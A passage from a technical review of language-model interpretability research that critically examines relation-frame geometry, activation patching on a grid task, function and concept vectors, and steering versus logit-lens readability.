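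Kobrosly describes the pattern as most uniform in the largest model. But the scores do not increase with model size. In the first set of prompts, the 8B model had a higher D(r,r) than the other two models at every number of arguments.

### Two simpler explanations for the signs

The definition of the measure seems to favour the expected rank. This is an inference from how Kobrosly builds the groups, and the paper does not test it. A relation with three arguments has only one kind of true group at k = 3, which contains all three arguments. At k = 2 it has three kinds (first and second, first and third, second and third), and the measure pools them. Suppose that every relation in a prompt has the same arrangement, and that this gives the first-and-second pairs a positive sign and the other pairs a negative one. The signs are then perfectly regular, but the pooled entropy is still 0.92, which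 limits D to 0.08. At k = 3, D can reach 1.

The peak is also unlikely to fall at rank 1. A scrambled group of one token is just a token with the same role from another relation, so the real and scrambled sets should have about the same entropy. Rank r has an advantage because it has only one possible combination of roles, and adding the predicate moves both this advantage and the expected peak to rank r + 1. Calculating the entropy separately for each combination of roles would remove the advantage.

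The signs may also reflect the tokens' positions in the text. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, averaged hidden states over many texts to isolate the part that depends only on position. Across layers, this part formed a smooth curve in a few dimensions, often a spiral. On a simple curve where the token at position t has coordinates (1, t), the determinant for tokens at positions s and t is t − s, which is positive whenever s comes first. With coordinates (1, t, t²), the determinant for three tokens taken in text order is also positive, and the pattern continues for larger groups.

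If each relation in a prompt lists its arguments in the same order, all the true groups would then have the same sign. Scrambled groups take their tokens from different sentences, often out of order, so their signs would be mixed. D would therefore be high even if the hidden states held no information about the relation. Real position curves are less regular, so this explanation is possible but not demonstrated. Kobrosly varied the templates partly to rule out fixed role positions, but a new template does not help if it also keeps the arguments in a fixed order within each prompt. Diego-Simón and colleagues address this problem more directly with the list of entities they added to their texts. They also tested untrained networks, which Kobrosly did not.

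### Editing a grid of YES and NO marks

The second experiment used 32 pairs of prompts, each describing a grid with rows A00 to A07 and columns B00 to B07. Each of the 64 cells is marked YES or NO. In the clean prompt, each row has its YES in the matching column, so A00 goes with B00 and A01 with B01. In the corrupt prompt, several rows have their YES in the same column. The model must choose the correct description from four options: the clean map, the corrupt map, all YES or all NO.

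The 405B model always chose correctly. The 70B model was right on every clean prompt and 87.5% of the corrupt ones. The 8B model was right 25% of the time on both kinds, no better than guessing, so Kobrosly bases the claims about steering only on the two larger models.

Kobrosly calls the hidden states of the tokens that express a relation, taken in a fixed order, a relation frame. The edits changed part of this frame, the hidden states at selected YES and NO marks after layer 5. Let C be the table of these hidden states, with one row per mark, and let μ be their average, the centroid. Subtracting μ from every row leaves what the paper calls the shape. The main edits to the corrupt run end at:

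Full: C_clean

Shape only: μ_corrupt + (C_clean − μ_clean)

Centroid only: C_corrupt + (μ_clean − μ_corrupt)

The full edit is ordinary activation patching at those positions. Another edit works on the subspace that the shape spans, rotating the corrupt subspace towards the clean one and rebuilding the vectors from the result. Kobrosly applied each edit in 20 equal steps, from no change to the full change, to see the effects of partial changes.

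Two scores measured the edit's effect. Behaviour recovery is the usual R, here based on the logit of the clean answer minus that of the corrupt answer. Geometry recovery compares hidden states at layer 35. For each row of the grid that changed, it measures how far the planes spanned by the row's token and the tokens of the two competing columns have moved towards their clean arrangement. The edit does not directly change these tokens, so this score measures its effect on later computation.

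| Edit at layer 5 | 70B: behaviour | 70B: geometry | 405B: behaviour | 405B: geometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.006 | 0.895 | 0.996 | 0.882 |
| Shape only | 1.006 | 0.895 | 0.995 | 0.881 |
| Subspace of the shape | 1.006 | 0.895 | 0.995 | 0.881 |
| Random rotation | 0.478 | 0.742 | 0.603 | 0.570 |
| Random subspace | 0.130 | 0.612 | 0.230 | 0.352 |
| Noise of equal size | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.023 | −0.027 |
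| Centroid only | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.000 |

Kobrosly concludes that the shape of the group of marks affects the answer, but the group's average and the size of the edit do not. The probability of the two irrelevant answers stayed low throughout, so the edits did not just make the models erratic.

The paper lists several more edits that recover about 1.0, but these results are not independent. Kobrosly points out that two of the methods are the same edit under different names. By their definitions, at least two others also end with the full set of clean vectors and differ only in how they produce it.

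A combined score is higher for routes on which behaviour and geometry recover together. It multiplies the two recoveries at each step and takes the area under the curve. If both rose steadily from 0 to 1, the score would be 0.33. The full edit scored 0.378 in the 70B model and 0.365 in the 405B model, while replacing the marks a few at a time scored 0.211 and 0.181. Kobrosly takes this as a sign that smooth paths follow the geometry better. A simpler explanation is that a grid with half of its wrong marks corrected still doesn't match the clean description, so the answer should change late.

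The partial recoveries from random rotations, 0.478 and 0.603, may also mean that the rotation erased the corrupt marks without restoring the clean ones. A corrupt run usually favours the wrong answer strongly, so any damage that makes the model less certain will raise the logit difference, an effect Heimersheim and Nanda warn about. If the logit difference is +10 in the clean run and −10 in the corrupt run, an edit that leaves the model with no preference gives a difference of 0, and R is 0.5.

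### Controls that keep the positions and break the pattern

Because the marks are important tokens, Kobrosly ran separate controls to test whether simply editing those positions would be enough. Some controls put the clean shape at the same marks, but in a random order or reflected along one axis. Others used the clean or corrupt shape from a different prompt. One added the clean-minus-corrupt difference to other tokens. The table also gives an orientation score, which applies the determinant signs from the first experiment to pairs and triples of marks. The score is 0 for the corrupt run and 1 for the clean run.

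| Edit at layer 5 | 70B: behaviour | 70B: orientation | 405B: behaviour | 405B: orientation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own clean shape | 1.006 | 1.348 | 0.991 | 0.992 |
| Clean shape from another prompt | 1.009 | 1.078 | 0.992 | 1.009 |
| Clean shape, order permuted | 0.140 | 0.551 | 0.093 | 0.659 |
| Clean shape, reflected | 0.004 | 0.096 | 0.005 | 0.170 |
| Clean difference at the wrong tokens | −0.096 | −0.310 | −0.040 | 0.434 |
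| Corrupt shape from another prompt | 0.024 | 0.018 | −0.001 | 0.078 |

The controls show that changing the vectors at the marks produces the clean answer only if the new vectors come from a clean run and are in the right order.

The clean shape from another prompt works as well as the prompt's own. However, all 32 prompts have the same clean map, so the donor's grid has its YES marks in the same cells. Kobrosly acknowledges this and claims only a portable format for that one map. Testing whether the model has a general format for clean relations would require donors whose clean grids show a different relation.

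### An arrangement of marks or just the marks?

The high recoveries may have little to do with geometry, though this is again an inference from the design. The clean and corrupt prompts differ only in their YES and NO marks. If an experimenter replaced every changed mark before the first layer, the corrupt run would become the clean run, and recovery would be exactly 1. Kobrosly made the replacement after layer 5, in models with 80 and 126 layers. By then, other tokens have had only a few layers to pick up information from the corrupt marks. If the selected positions include every changed mark, the full edit nearly recreates the clean run, and any model that can do the task should show a recovery close to 1. The geometry recovery of about 0.89 also fits this explanation, since the remaining tokens did pick up some information from the corrupt marks before the edit.

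Experiments on other models support the idea that the information would still be at the marks. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) corrupted some tokens in a prompt and then restored clean hidden states one position at a time. In the first layer of a 10-layer model trained on number sequences, restoring a corrupted position had about 20 times the effect of restoring any other. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring the other positions had more effect. Pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters showed the same shift, at a depth that varied with the task.

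The shift can come late. In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) studied a 28-layer model that scores each answer option at a special marker token. They moved the options' names onto the wrong descriptions, then restored the markers' hidden states from the original prompt. This undid the effect of the swap only from layer 16. Information from the names reached the markers mainly in layers 14 to 19, so until then the relevant difference was largely still at the names' own tokens. Tokens in that model can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, so the exact depth may not carry over to Llama.

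Heimersheim and Nanda similarly note that a hidden state taken from layer N of a clean run already includes the effects of clean values in all earlier layers, so a successful patch doesn't show which of the state's properties matter. Here, the clean vectors contain their arrangement, but also the fact that one cell is YES and another is NO.

A small example shows how far that plain fact goes. Suppose that every YES mark has the hidden state y and every NO mark has n, whatever its position. In one row of the grid, the clean marks are (y, n) and the corrupt marks are (n, y), because the YES has moved to another column. Both pairs have the same average, (y + n)/2. The main results then follow without any geometry that involves several tokens:

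- **Centroid only.** The two centroids are identical, so the edit adds nothing and recovery is 0.
- **Shape only.** With identical centroids, this is the same as the full edit, and recovery is 1.
- **Reflected shape.** Reflecting (y, n) along the line between y and n gives (n, y), which is the corrupt run again, and recovery is 0.
- **Shapes from other prompts.** If the marks correspond, a clean donor supplies (y, n) and a corrupt donor supplies (n, y), so recovery is 1 and 0.

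The example assumes that the clean and corrupt grids have the same number of YES marks, as the paper's description suggests, since each row seems to keep one YES that only changes column. If so, the centroid edit is a weak control, because it is almost zero in size and cannot have an effect. Near-identical results for the full and shape-only edits would then be expected. Noise of equal size is a better control for the size of the edit, but in a space of thousands of dimensions, random noise has almost no component along the one direction that separates YES from NO.

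Permuting the clean marks puts YES and NO in the wrong cells. The resulting grid does not match the clean description and may sometimes fit the corrupt one better, since a permuted grid can easily have two YES marks in one column. A model that reads the marks one by one would therefore also show low behaviour recovery.

These results don't rule out that the arrangement matters. The edits show that both models' answers depend on the hidden states at particular marks, and that the row and column tokens at layer 35 depend on them too. Showing that the arrangement itself matters would need a different control. One option is to rotate the whole clean shape rigidly, which changes each vector but keeps the distances and angles between the marks. If the model uses only the arrangement, the edit should still work. Kobrosly's random rotation doesn't test this because it started from the corrupt shape.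 Another option is to apply the edits at a range of later layers, which Kobrosly lists as future work.

### Were the signs and the edits about the same thing?

The sign measurements came from the arguments of synthetic relations, at layers 40 to 55 of the 70B model and 30 to 40 of the 405B model. The edits changed YES and NO marks at layer 5. In the two larger models, the first experiment measured no layer earlier than 20. Kobrosly answers that the experiments share a class of object, an ordered group of hidden states that a relation picks out, and need not share the same tokens or layer. On this view, the first experiment gives a reason to treat the group as one object, and the second shows that moving such an object changes behaviour.

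The orientation score is the only direct connection, because it applies determinant signs to the edited marks. It rose with successful edits, but an edit that makes the marks' hidden states nearly clean will also make most measurements of those marks nearly clean, so the rise is weak evidence that the model uses orientation. The cases where orientation and behaviour recovered by different amounts are more informative. The permuted shapes restored 0.55 and 0.66 of the orientation score but only 0.14 and 0.09 of the behaviour. In the 405B model, adding the clean difference at the wrong tokens restored 0.43 of the orientation score and none of the behaviour. A partly restored orientation score is therefore a poor predictor of the model's answer.

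The score also varies a lot between runs. The shape-only edit in the 70B model restored 0.560 of the orientation in the main run and 1.348 in the run with the extra controls, although behaviour recovery was 1.006 in both. Kobrosly explains values above 1 as overshoot and warns against comparing geometry scores across the two runs. The measure may be coarse, because the runs used eight groups of marks per prompt and the entropy of eight signs can take only five values. The score is also divided by the difference between the clean and corrupt runs, which amplifies the noise if that difference is small.

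The 8B model raises a similar problem for the geometry score at the row and column tokens. The full edit restored 0.922 of that score, more than in either of the larger models, although the 8B model could not do the task. Its behaviour scores are meaningless because its clean and corrupt logits differed by only 0.029 on average. The row and column tokens can evidently take on their clean arrangement even when the model doesn't answer correctly.

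Kobrosly does not claim to have found the circuit that builds or reads a relation frame. The evidence for steering comes from one type of prompt, one pair of layers and two models, both run with their weights compressed to 4 bits. Kobrosly also notes that a peak at the expected rank does not mean the lower ranks are inactive. In ordinary text, it may be hard to tell how many arguments a relation has, because the information can be spread over syntax and context.

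The edit copies or transforms hidden states from a clean run without using the determinant signs, whereas the polar probe's steering vector comes from the probe's matrix. A more direct test of the link would use the signs to design the edit, for example by changing the orientation of a group of arguments in the first set of prompts and checking whether the model then assigns them different roles.

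## Function vectors and concept vectors: the effect of prompt format

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) measured and edited every attention head of four language models using the same prompts, whereas Kobrosly measured one set of hidden states and edited another. They used the edits to rank heads by how much they helped the model reach the right answer, and the measurements to rank heads by how well their outputs grouped prompts that share a concept, such as "antonym", regardless of format. In all four models, the two rankings had no heads in common among their top five. The edit-based ranking comes from earlier work on function vectors, which had suggested that a single vector can represent a task in almost any kind of prompt.

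### A task in one vector

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model continues with "Yellow". Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether the model compresses the examples into one hidden state before it applies them. They replaced "Corn" with an unrelated word, "Plum", and stored the hidden state at the last arrow after a middle layer. Then they ran the model on "Corn →" with no examples and overwrote the state at the arrow with the stored one. Across 18 tasks, the models kept 80% to 90% of the accuracy they had with the examples in the prompt. Without the examples or the edit, accuracy was 10% to 20%.

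Inserting the stored state could even override the examples in a prompt. In one test, the prompt's examples put verbs into the past tense, but the inserted state came from examples of the "-ing" form. The model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of conflicting tasks, the model followed the inserted state 77% and 78% of the time.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced this effect to particular attention heads. They first computed each head's average output ā at the last token, over many prompts with worked examples of a task. They then made corrupt prompts p̃ by shuffling the examples' answers, so that the examples no longer showed a consistent task. A head's causal indirect effect (CIE) is the gain in the probability of the correct answer y when ā replaces the head's output in a corrupt prompt:

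CIE(head) = P(y | p̃, output set to ā) − P(y | p̃)

Averaging the CIE over prompts and tasks gives the average indirect effect (AIE). The function vector for a task is the sum of ā over the heads with the highest AIE. Todd and colleagues used 10 heads in GPT-J.

With no examples in the prompt, adding a function vector to the last token's hidden state about a third of the way through the model raised accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for Llama 2 70B. Adding the average hidden state instead raised GPT-J's accuracy only to 9.5%. These figures cover only questions that the model could answer after seeing ten examples. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that function vectors can steer a model even where the logit lens cannot read the answer.

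Function vectors also worked in prompts that looked very different from the ones they came from. GPT-J completed the sentence "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with an antonym 0.3% of the time, and adding the antonym vector raised this to 67.7%. Across 20 other templates with no examples, the vectors raised average accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0%. All these vectors came from lists of worked examples, so the tests varied only the prompts that received them.

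Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from written instructions, such as "Map a country to its capital city", as well as from examples. Adding the instruction vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. Of the 20 most influential heads for each kind of prompt, only 7 were shared in the Llama-3.2-3B models and 4 in the Llama-3.1-8B models. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, though in some models adding the same vector twice worked about as well.

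### Two rankings of the same heads

Opiełka and colleagues used seven concepts that relate one word to another: antonym, synonym, category (apple, fruit), cause and effect (rain, wet), translation, past tense and plural. Each concept appeared in three formats. The first was an open-ended English prompt with five worked examples and then one for the model to complete. The second was the same but in French or Spanish. The third was a multiple-choice prompt with three worked examples in English, each with four options and a letter as the answer. Each of the 21 combinations had 50 prompts, for a total of 1,050. They tested Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen 2.5 (7B and 72B).

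The causal ranking used the AIE, averaged over every combination d of concept and format:

AIE(head) = mean over d of [mean CIE(head) over the corrupt prompts in d]

The other ranking used representational similarity analysis (RSA) on one head at a time. If v_i is the head's output for prompt i, the similarity of two prompts is S_ij = cos(v_i, v_j). The researchers compared these similarities with a design matrix D, in which D_ij is 1 if prompts i and j share a concept and 0 if they don't. The head's score is

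Concept-RSA(head) = ρ(S_ij, D_ij), over all pairs of prompts

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which depends on the order of the similarities and not on their size.

Suppose there are two heads, A and B, and four prompts that express two concepts in two formats. Each cell below gives the similarity for head A, then for head B.

| | Antonym, open-ended | Antonym, multiple-choice | Plural, open-ended |
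|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym, multiple-choice | 0.9 / 0.2 | | |
| Plural, open-ended | 0.2 / 0.9 | 0.2 / 0.2 | |
| Plural, multiple-choice | 0.2 / 0.2 | 0.2 / 0.9 | 0.9 / 0.2 |

Head A's outputs are similar exactly when the concept matches, so its ρ is 1, while head B's are similar when the format matches, and its ρ is −0.5. As with a probe, a high score doesn't show that later layers use the output. A concept vector sums the outputs of the heads with the highest concept-RSA scores, just as a function vector sums the outputs of the heads with the highest AIE.

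The table shows how many heads the two rankings shared. The last column gives the number that two unrelated rankings would share on average, calculated from the number of heads in each model.

| Model | Shared in top 5 | Shared in top 20 | Shared in top 100 | Expected by chance in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 | 13 |
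| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 | 2 |

The heads with the strongest causal effects are not the ones that best group prompts by concept. Some heads do rank high on both measures, since the top 100 heads on each measure have at least about three times as many heads in common as chance would give. It is unclear how much the overlap in the top 100 matters, because most heads have an AIE close to zero and many of the top 100 may have little effect on the answer.

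### How different are function vectors from different formats?

In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same type of prompt were very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90. Function vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal (a cosine near 0) when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. Concept vectors grouped mainly by concept and more weakly by format, with an average similarity of 0.55. The comparison favours concept vectors, because their heads were chosen using RSA for grouping these prompts by concept. This choice of heads doesn't affect the finding that function vectors were nearly orthogonal across formats.

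The function vectors still grouped by format when Opiełka and colleagues rewrote the multiple-choice prompts so that the answer was a word, as in the open-ended prompts, instead of a letter. The difference between formats also goes beyond which heads are active. Three heads in Llama 3.1 70B were among the ten most influential in every format, but their outputs for the same concept were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts.

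Opiełka and colleagues infer that function vectors represent something like "antonym in multiple-choice format", with no format-independent concept that a linear readout could find. The similarities alone don't establish this. For example, each function vector could be the sum of a format part, with 90% of its squared length, and a concept part, with the other 10%, with all the different parts orthogonal to one another. Vectors for two concepts in the same format would then have a similarity of 0.9. Vectors for one concept in two formats would be nearly orthogonal, with a similarity of 0.1, even though their concept parts are identical. Subtracting each format's average vector before the comparison would reveal the shared part.

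There is some evidence that format can act like this. *From Stories to Features* (2026) measured how vectors for 1,036 concepts moved when the prompt format changed, though it built them differently from those of Opiełka and colleagues. Ten directions accounted for 71% to 75% of the movement, compared with the 0.2% to 0.3% expected if the movement had no preferred directions. Most of the movement was therefore a shift common to many concepts.

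Another experiment by Opiełka and colleagues suggests that their function vectors also share a component across prompt formats. They patched heads' average outputs from multiple-choice prompts into corrupt open-ended prompts in English. The most effective head raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.23, so its output must have carried task information that the open-ended prompt could use. Patching from open-ended English into multiple-choice prompts had almost no effect, at most 0.02. None of the top five concept-vector heads was among the five most effective heads in any of the six pairings of formats, so patching within a single format does not by itself explain their absence from the top of the causal ranking.

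### Steering the answer to "salty"

To compare how the two kinds of vector change a model's output, Opiełka and colleagues wrote ambiguous prompts. Each contained three examples of one concept, two examples of English-to-French translation, and then a final word, which models usually translated. The researchers added a function vector or a concept vector for the first concept to the last token's hidden state and measured the change in the answer's probability.

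When "salty" followed antonym examples, Llama 3.1 70B originally assigned a probability of 49% to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows the tokens whose probability each antonym vector increased most, in percentage points.

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56, "fresh" +16 | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8 |
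| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9 |
| Multiple-choice English | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12 |

"Su" and "dou" are presumably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", French words for sweet. The function vector from French prompts therefore carried both the concept and the language. The function vector from multiple-choice prompts mostly promoted the bracket that precedes an answer letter, while the concept vector still promoted "sweet".

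The strength of the edit may explain why multiple-choice outputs helped in the patching experiment but produced a bracket here. Patching replaced one head's output at its normal size, whereas steering added the outputs of five heads multiplied by 10. If the format part is much larger than the concept part, an edit this strong could easily make the model produce formatting instead of the answer. Opiełka and colleagues used the same strength for both kinds of vector and chose it on antonym prompts, so "salty" is a favourable example.

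Across the other concepts and models, function vectors gave the largest gains when they came from open-ended English prompts, the same format as the test. They often lost their effect when they came from another format, especially multiple choice, though some concepts were exceptions. Concept vectors had smaller effects that varied less with their source. Steering with concept vectors from different formats also produced more similar next-token probabilities, across the model's full vocabulary, than steering with function vectors did. This comparison favors weak vectors, because a vector with no effect would leave the probabilities unchanged whatever format it came from.

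A test in Spanish is better evidence that concept vectors do not encode the prompt's language. The prompts mixed Spanish antonyms with Spanish-to-English translations, and the concept vector came from English antonym prompts. This vector steered the model towards the Spanish antonym, such as "muerto" for "vivo", rather than an English word. Function vectors and concept vectors both had smaller effects than in the original test.

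Concept vectors had almost no effect on prompts without examples. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function vectors can start a task, while concept vectors can only strengthen one already in the prompt. The results on ambiguous prompts may have another explanation. Because these prompts offer only two tasks, an edit that disrupted translation might favour antonyms even if it carried no information about them. Adding the concept vector for a third concept, such as plurals, would be a good control.

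### Heads that write the name of the task

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) found a representation that is stable across prompt styles and can start a task. The researchers applied the logit lens to the outputs of individual attention heads. Some heads had outputs that decoded into words for the task, such as "cities" when the prompt asked for a capital or "opposite" when it asked for an antonym. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an average of 73% of these "lexical task heads" were the same for instructions as for worked examples.

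The researchers then patched the heads' average outputs into bare prompts such as "Japan:" and scaled them up. This recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task. Outputs from instructions and from examples had similar effects, but outputs from a related task, such as naming Japan's currency, did not work. Lexical task heads were largely separate from function-vector heads.

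These results don't directly contradict those for concept vectors. Both of Yang and colleagues' prompt styles ask for a word, so the study didn't test whether the heads are stable across a format change as large as the switch to multiple choice. The definition of a lexical task head is also loose, since a head qualifies if at least one of its top ten decoded words describes the task in at least 10% of prompts.

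### Detection and execution, or a backup?

Opiełka and colleagues suggest two explanations for why a model would have both kinds of head. Concept-vector heads might detect the concept and pass it to function-vector heads, which carry out the task. Or the two kinds might work independently, with the concept-vector heads forming a backup circuit that has little effect on ordinary prompts.

Removing heads could help distinguish these explanations. If concept-vector heads detect the concept and pass it to the function-vector heads, removing them while the model processes an ordinary prompt should change the function-vector heads' outputs and lower accuracy. If they are a backup, removing them should lower accuracy only slightly while the function-vector heads are intact, but much more once those heads are also removed. The two kinds of head lie in similar layers, which makes a simple sequence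 from one to the other less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) carried out part of this test in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*. Their task was to continue abstract patterns of ordinary words, such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. They ranked the heads of 17 models by a similar causal score and, separately, by a similar RSA score, then set the outputs of more and more heads to zero. Removing heads in the causal order reduced accuracy by up to 42.6 percentage points more than removing random heads. Removing them in the RSA order reduced accuracy by up to 20.7 points more than random removal, and accuracy fell more than with random removal in all 17 models.

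Concept-vector heads therefore matter in ordinary prompts, at least on this task, which is evidence against their being a backup that is idle until needed. They could still form a parallel circuit that always contributes something. The losses peaked after the researchers removed 12.5% of all heads in the causal order and 19.5% in the RSA order. Sets this large probably share many heads, so removing heads that are in both may have caused some of the losses. The random heads also came from a different mix of layers.

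In Llama-3.1-70B, a classifier identified the pattern from the outputs of concept-vector heads in every trial, while the model completed only 70.5% of the patterns correctly. When Pinier and colleagues removed 130 heads that attend to repeated items, the model's accuracy fell to 65.0%, but the classifier still identified every pattern correctly.

Yang and colleagues found that strengthening lexical task heads increased the number of later heads whose outputs decoded to the correct answer. The detection account needs a link of this kind, but lexical task heads are not the heads that RSA selects, and the later heads are not function-vector heads. The failure of concept vectors on prompts without examples is also a problem for the detection account. If function-vector heads act on a signal from concept-vector heads, supplying that signal should make the model perform the task, unless the function-vector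 heads need something else from the examples.

### Matching objects or relations in images

*Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta et al., 2026) applies RSA and patching to vision-language models, which take both images and text. Each trial shows two sample images and gives them a made-up name, such as "XXX". Both samples might show a small, a large and a small shape in a row. The model must then say whether image A or image B is also an XXX. One option, the relational match, repeats the small-large-small pattern with new objects. The other, the object match, reuses objects from the samples but breaks the pattern. Every trial appears with the options in both orders, so a model that always answers "A" chooses the relational match 50% of the time.

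For the RSA, the researchers took the hidden state at each image's last token, computed the similarities among the four images at every layer, and correlated these with two target matrices. In the relational target, the relational match is similar to both samples, while in the object target, the object match is similar to both. As with heads A and B above, a layer that fits one target perfectly scores −0.5 on the other, so the two scores tend to move in opposite directions.

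In Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, the object score was higher in the early layers and the relational score was higher in the later ones. The scores crossed about 45% of the way through the 4B model and 30% of the way through the 9B model. The 4B model chose the relational match in 77.3% of trials, and the 9B model did so in 89.3%. In the 0.8B model, the object score was higher at every layer. If this had controlled its answers, the model should have preferred the object match, but it chose the relational match in 50.0% of trials. It apparently tends to answer "A" whatever the images show.

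The patching experiment used Gemma-4-26B, which has 30 layers. In the clean run the relational match was image A, and in the corrupt run it was image B. The researchers patched each head's output at the final token from the corrupt run into the clean run and measured the change in the logit difference ("A" minus "B"). Head 12 in layer 28 had the strongest effect in favour of the relational match, and patching it lowered the difference by 1.02. Head 11 in layer 12 had the strongest effect in favour of the object match. In five other models, the strongest relational head was also in the second half of the network.

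Minegishi and colleagues describe two competing circuits, an early one for objects and a late one for relations. The depths of the two heads fit the RSA results, but the RSA used the images' tokens, while the patches changed the token that produces the answer. The clean and corrupt runs also differ in which letter is correct, so a late head that only carries the chosen letter would look like a relational head.

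The researchers set the outputs of the relational heads to zero to test whether these heads were necessary. They asked the model either to answer directly or to think step by step first, with 60 judgements in each condition.

| Heads removed from Gemma-4-26B | Relational matches, direct answer | Relational matches, after written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Strongest relational head | 86.7% | 100% |
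| Three strongest relational heads | 50.0% | 100% |

If two circuits were competing, removing the relational one should let the object circuit determine the answer, and the score for direct answers should fall well below 50%. A score of exactly 50% fits better with a model that has lost the connection between the images and the answer letter. Results on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles about coloured grids with no answer letters, give some support to the relational interpretation, because removing the same three heads reduced accuracy more than removing three random heads did. However, the random heads could come from any layer, and late heads may matter more in general.

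The model did not need the three heads when it wrote out its reasoning. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that the model reaches the relational answer by a separate route when it reasons in words, but they do not identify the mechanism. One possibility is that once the model has written down the pattern and the matching image, it can take the answer from that text when generating later tokens. The ablation therefore shows that the heads are necessary for direct answers, but not that the model needs them to recognise the relation.

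## Steering that works where the answer cannot yet be read: the effect of layer

A function vector added in the first half of a network can make a model answer correctly on prompts where the logit lens does not reveal the answer at any layer. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf had expected steering to fail wherever the lens did. The result is less surprising given that the lens tests for the answer to one prompt (such as "Paris"), while the vector must carry something common to all prompts for the task.

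### Twelve tasks, six models and a threshold

Nadaf used 12 tasks, such as giving a word's antonym, a country's capital or a word's first letter. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, each in a base version and an "instruct" version trained further to follow instructions. Each task had eight templates, ranging from "The capital of {X} is" to "capital({X}) =". The vector for one template at layer ℓ is

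v_ℓ = mean of h_ℓ with five worked examples − mean of h_ℓ with no examples

where h_ℓ is the last token's hidden state and both means cover the same 15 inputs. Todd and colleagues had instead summed the outputs of selected attention heads.

For the edit, Nadaf added αv_ℓ to the last token of 50 prompts without examples and let the model generate a few tokens, usually up to five. An output counted as correct if it contained the expected answer. The steering score is somewhat too high because it is the best result from at least 128 combinations of layer and strength, selected and scored on the same prompts.

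The lens test also used prompts without examples, but without the vector. It counted a success if the first token of the right answer ranked in the top ten, and the score comes from the best layer. A task was steerable or readable in a model if the corresponding score was above 0.10. The 72 pairs of task and model divided as follows:

| | Steerable | Not steerable |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | 58 | 3 |
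| Not readable | 10 | 1 |

In one of the ten cases, capitals on the base version of Llama, adding a vector at layer 4 of 32 gave 88% accuracy with the best template. The lens score never rose above 5.6%.

The imbalance between 10 and 3 depends on how the templates are combined. The paper defines steerability by the average over eight templates, but its counts match the results for the best template. For example, the ten include naming the category of a thing on base Llama, which averaged 8.5% and reached 40% on only one template. Under the stated rule, the paper's tables give 9 pairs that are steerable but not readable and 8 that are readable but not steerable. Three of those 8 involve reversing a text's sentiment, for which the readability score had only two possible outcomes, so guessing would usually pass the threshold. The other five involve spelling words backwards or capitalising them.

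The threshold also counts the two methods as agreeing in some cases where their scores differ widely. For capitalising words on base Llama, the steering score is 90% and the lens score is 12%.

### Reading one run and steering another

Without the vector, base Llama gave the right capital 8% of the time, compared with 84% after five examples. The logit lens at the last layer is the model's own output, so a low score there means that the unsteered model was not about to write the capital, and the lens can't be expected to find it. The steering score comes from a different run, in which the vector has changed the computation.

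Nadaf therefore also applied the lens to the steered runs. For colours on the instruct version of Mistral, the lens score rose from 1.2% to 91.8%. On base Llama, it reached at most 7.8% for capitals and 3.5% for first letters. Nadaf concludes that the vectors write the answer into Mistral's hidden states, but work in Llama and Gemma in a way the lens cannot detect, such as by changing attention.

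The Llama figures are hard to reconcile with 88% accuracy. If the steered model wrote the capital as its next token, the capital would have to appear in the lens output at the last layer. The capital may have come second or third among the five tokens, which counts as a success in the steering test but not in the lens test. Or the lens test may have used the wrong token, since many models have separate tokens for a word with and without a space before it. For first letters, Nadaf checked the version without a space, although a letter that follows "The first letter of apple is" would normally have one.

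Other evidence for a difference between the model families is mixed. Steering raised the lens score by only 7.8 points for capitals on instruct Mistral, so the answers are not always readable there either. Nadaf also cites activation patching between templates, but those results do not separate Mistral from Llama and Gemma. The average recovery in the two Mistral models (0.22 and 0.18) was between the values for Llama (0.28 and 0.30) and Gemma (0.21 and 0.10).

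### The tuned lens and a trained probe

To correct for the mismatch between intermediate layers and the unembedding, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, trained a matrix A_ℓ and a vector b_ℓ for each layer:

TunedLens_ℓ(h) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ)

They chose A_ℓ and b_ℓ to make the result match the model's final probabilities as closely as possible. On an example text in GPT-Neo-2.7B, the tuned lens gave sensible predictions before layer 21, while the logit lens gave none. As *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) points out, the logit lens measures how close a state is to one from which the answer can be read directly, while the tuned lens predicts what the state will become after further processing.

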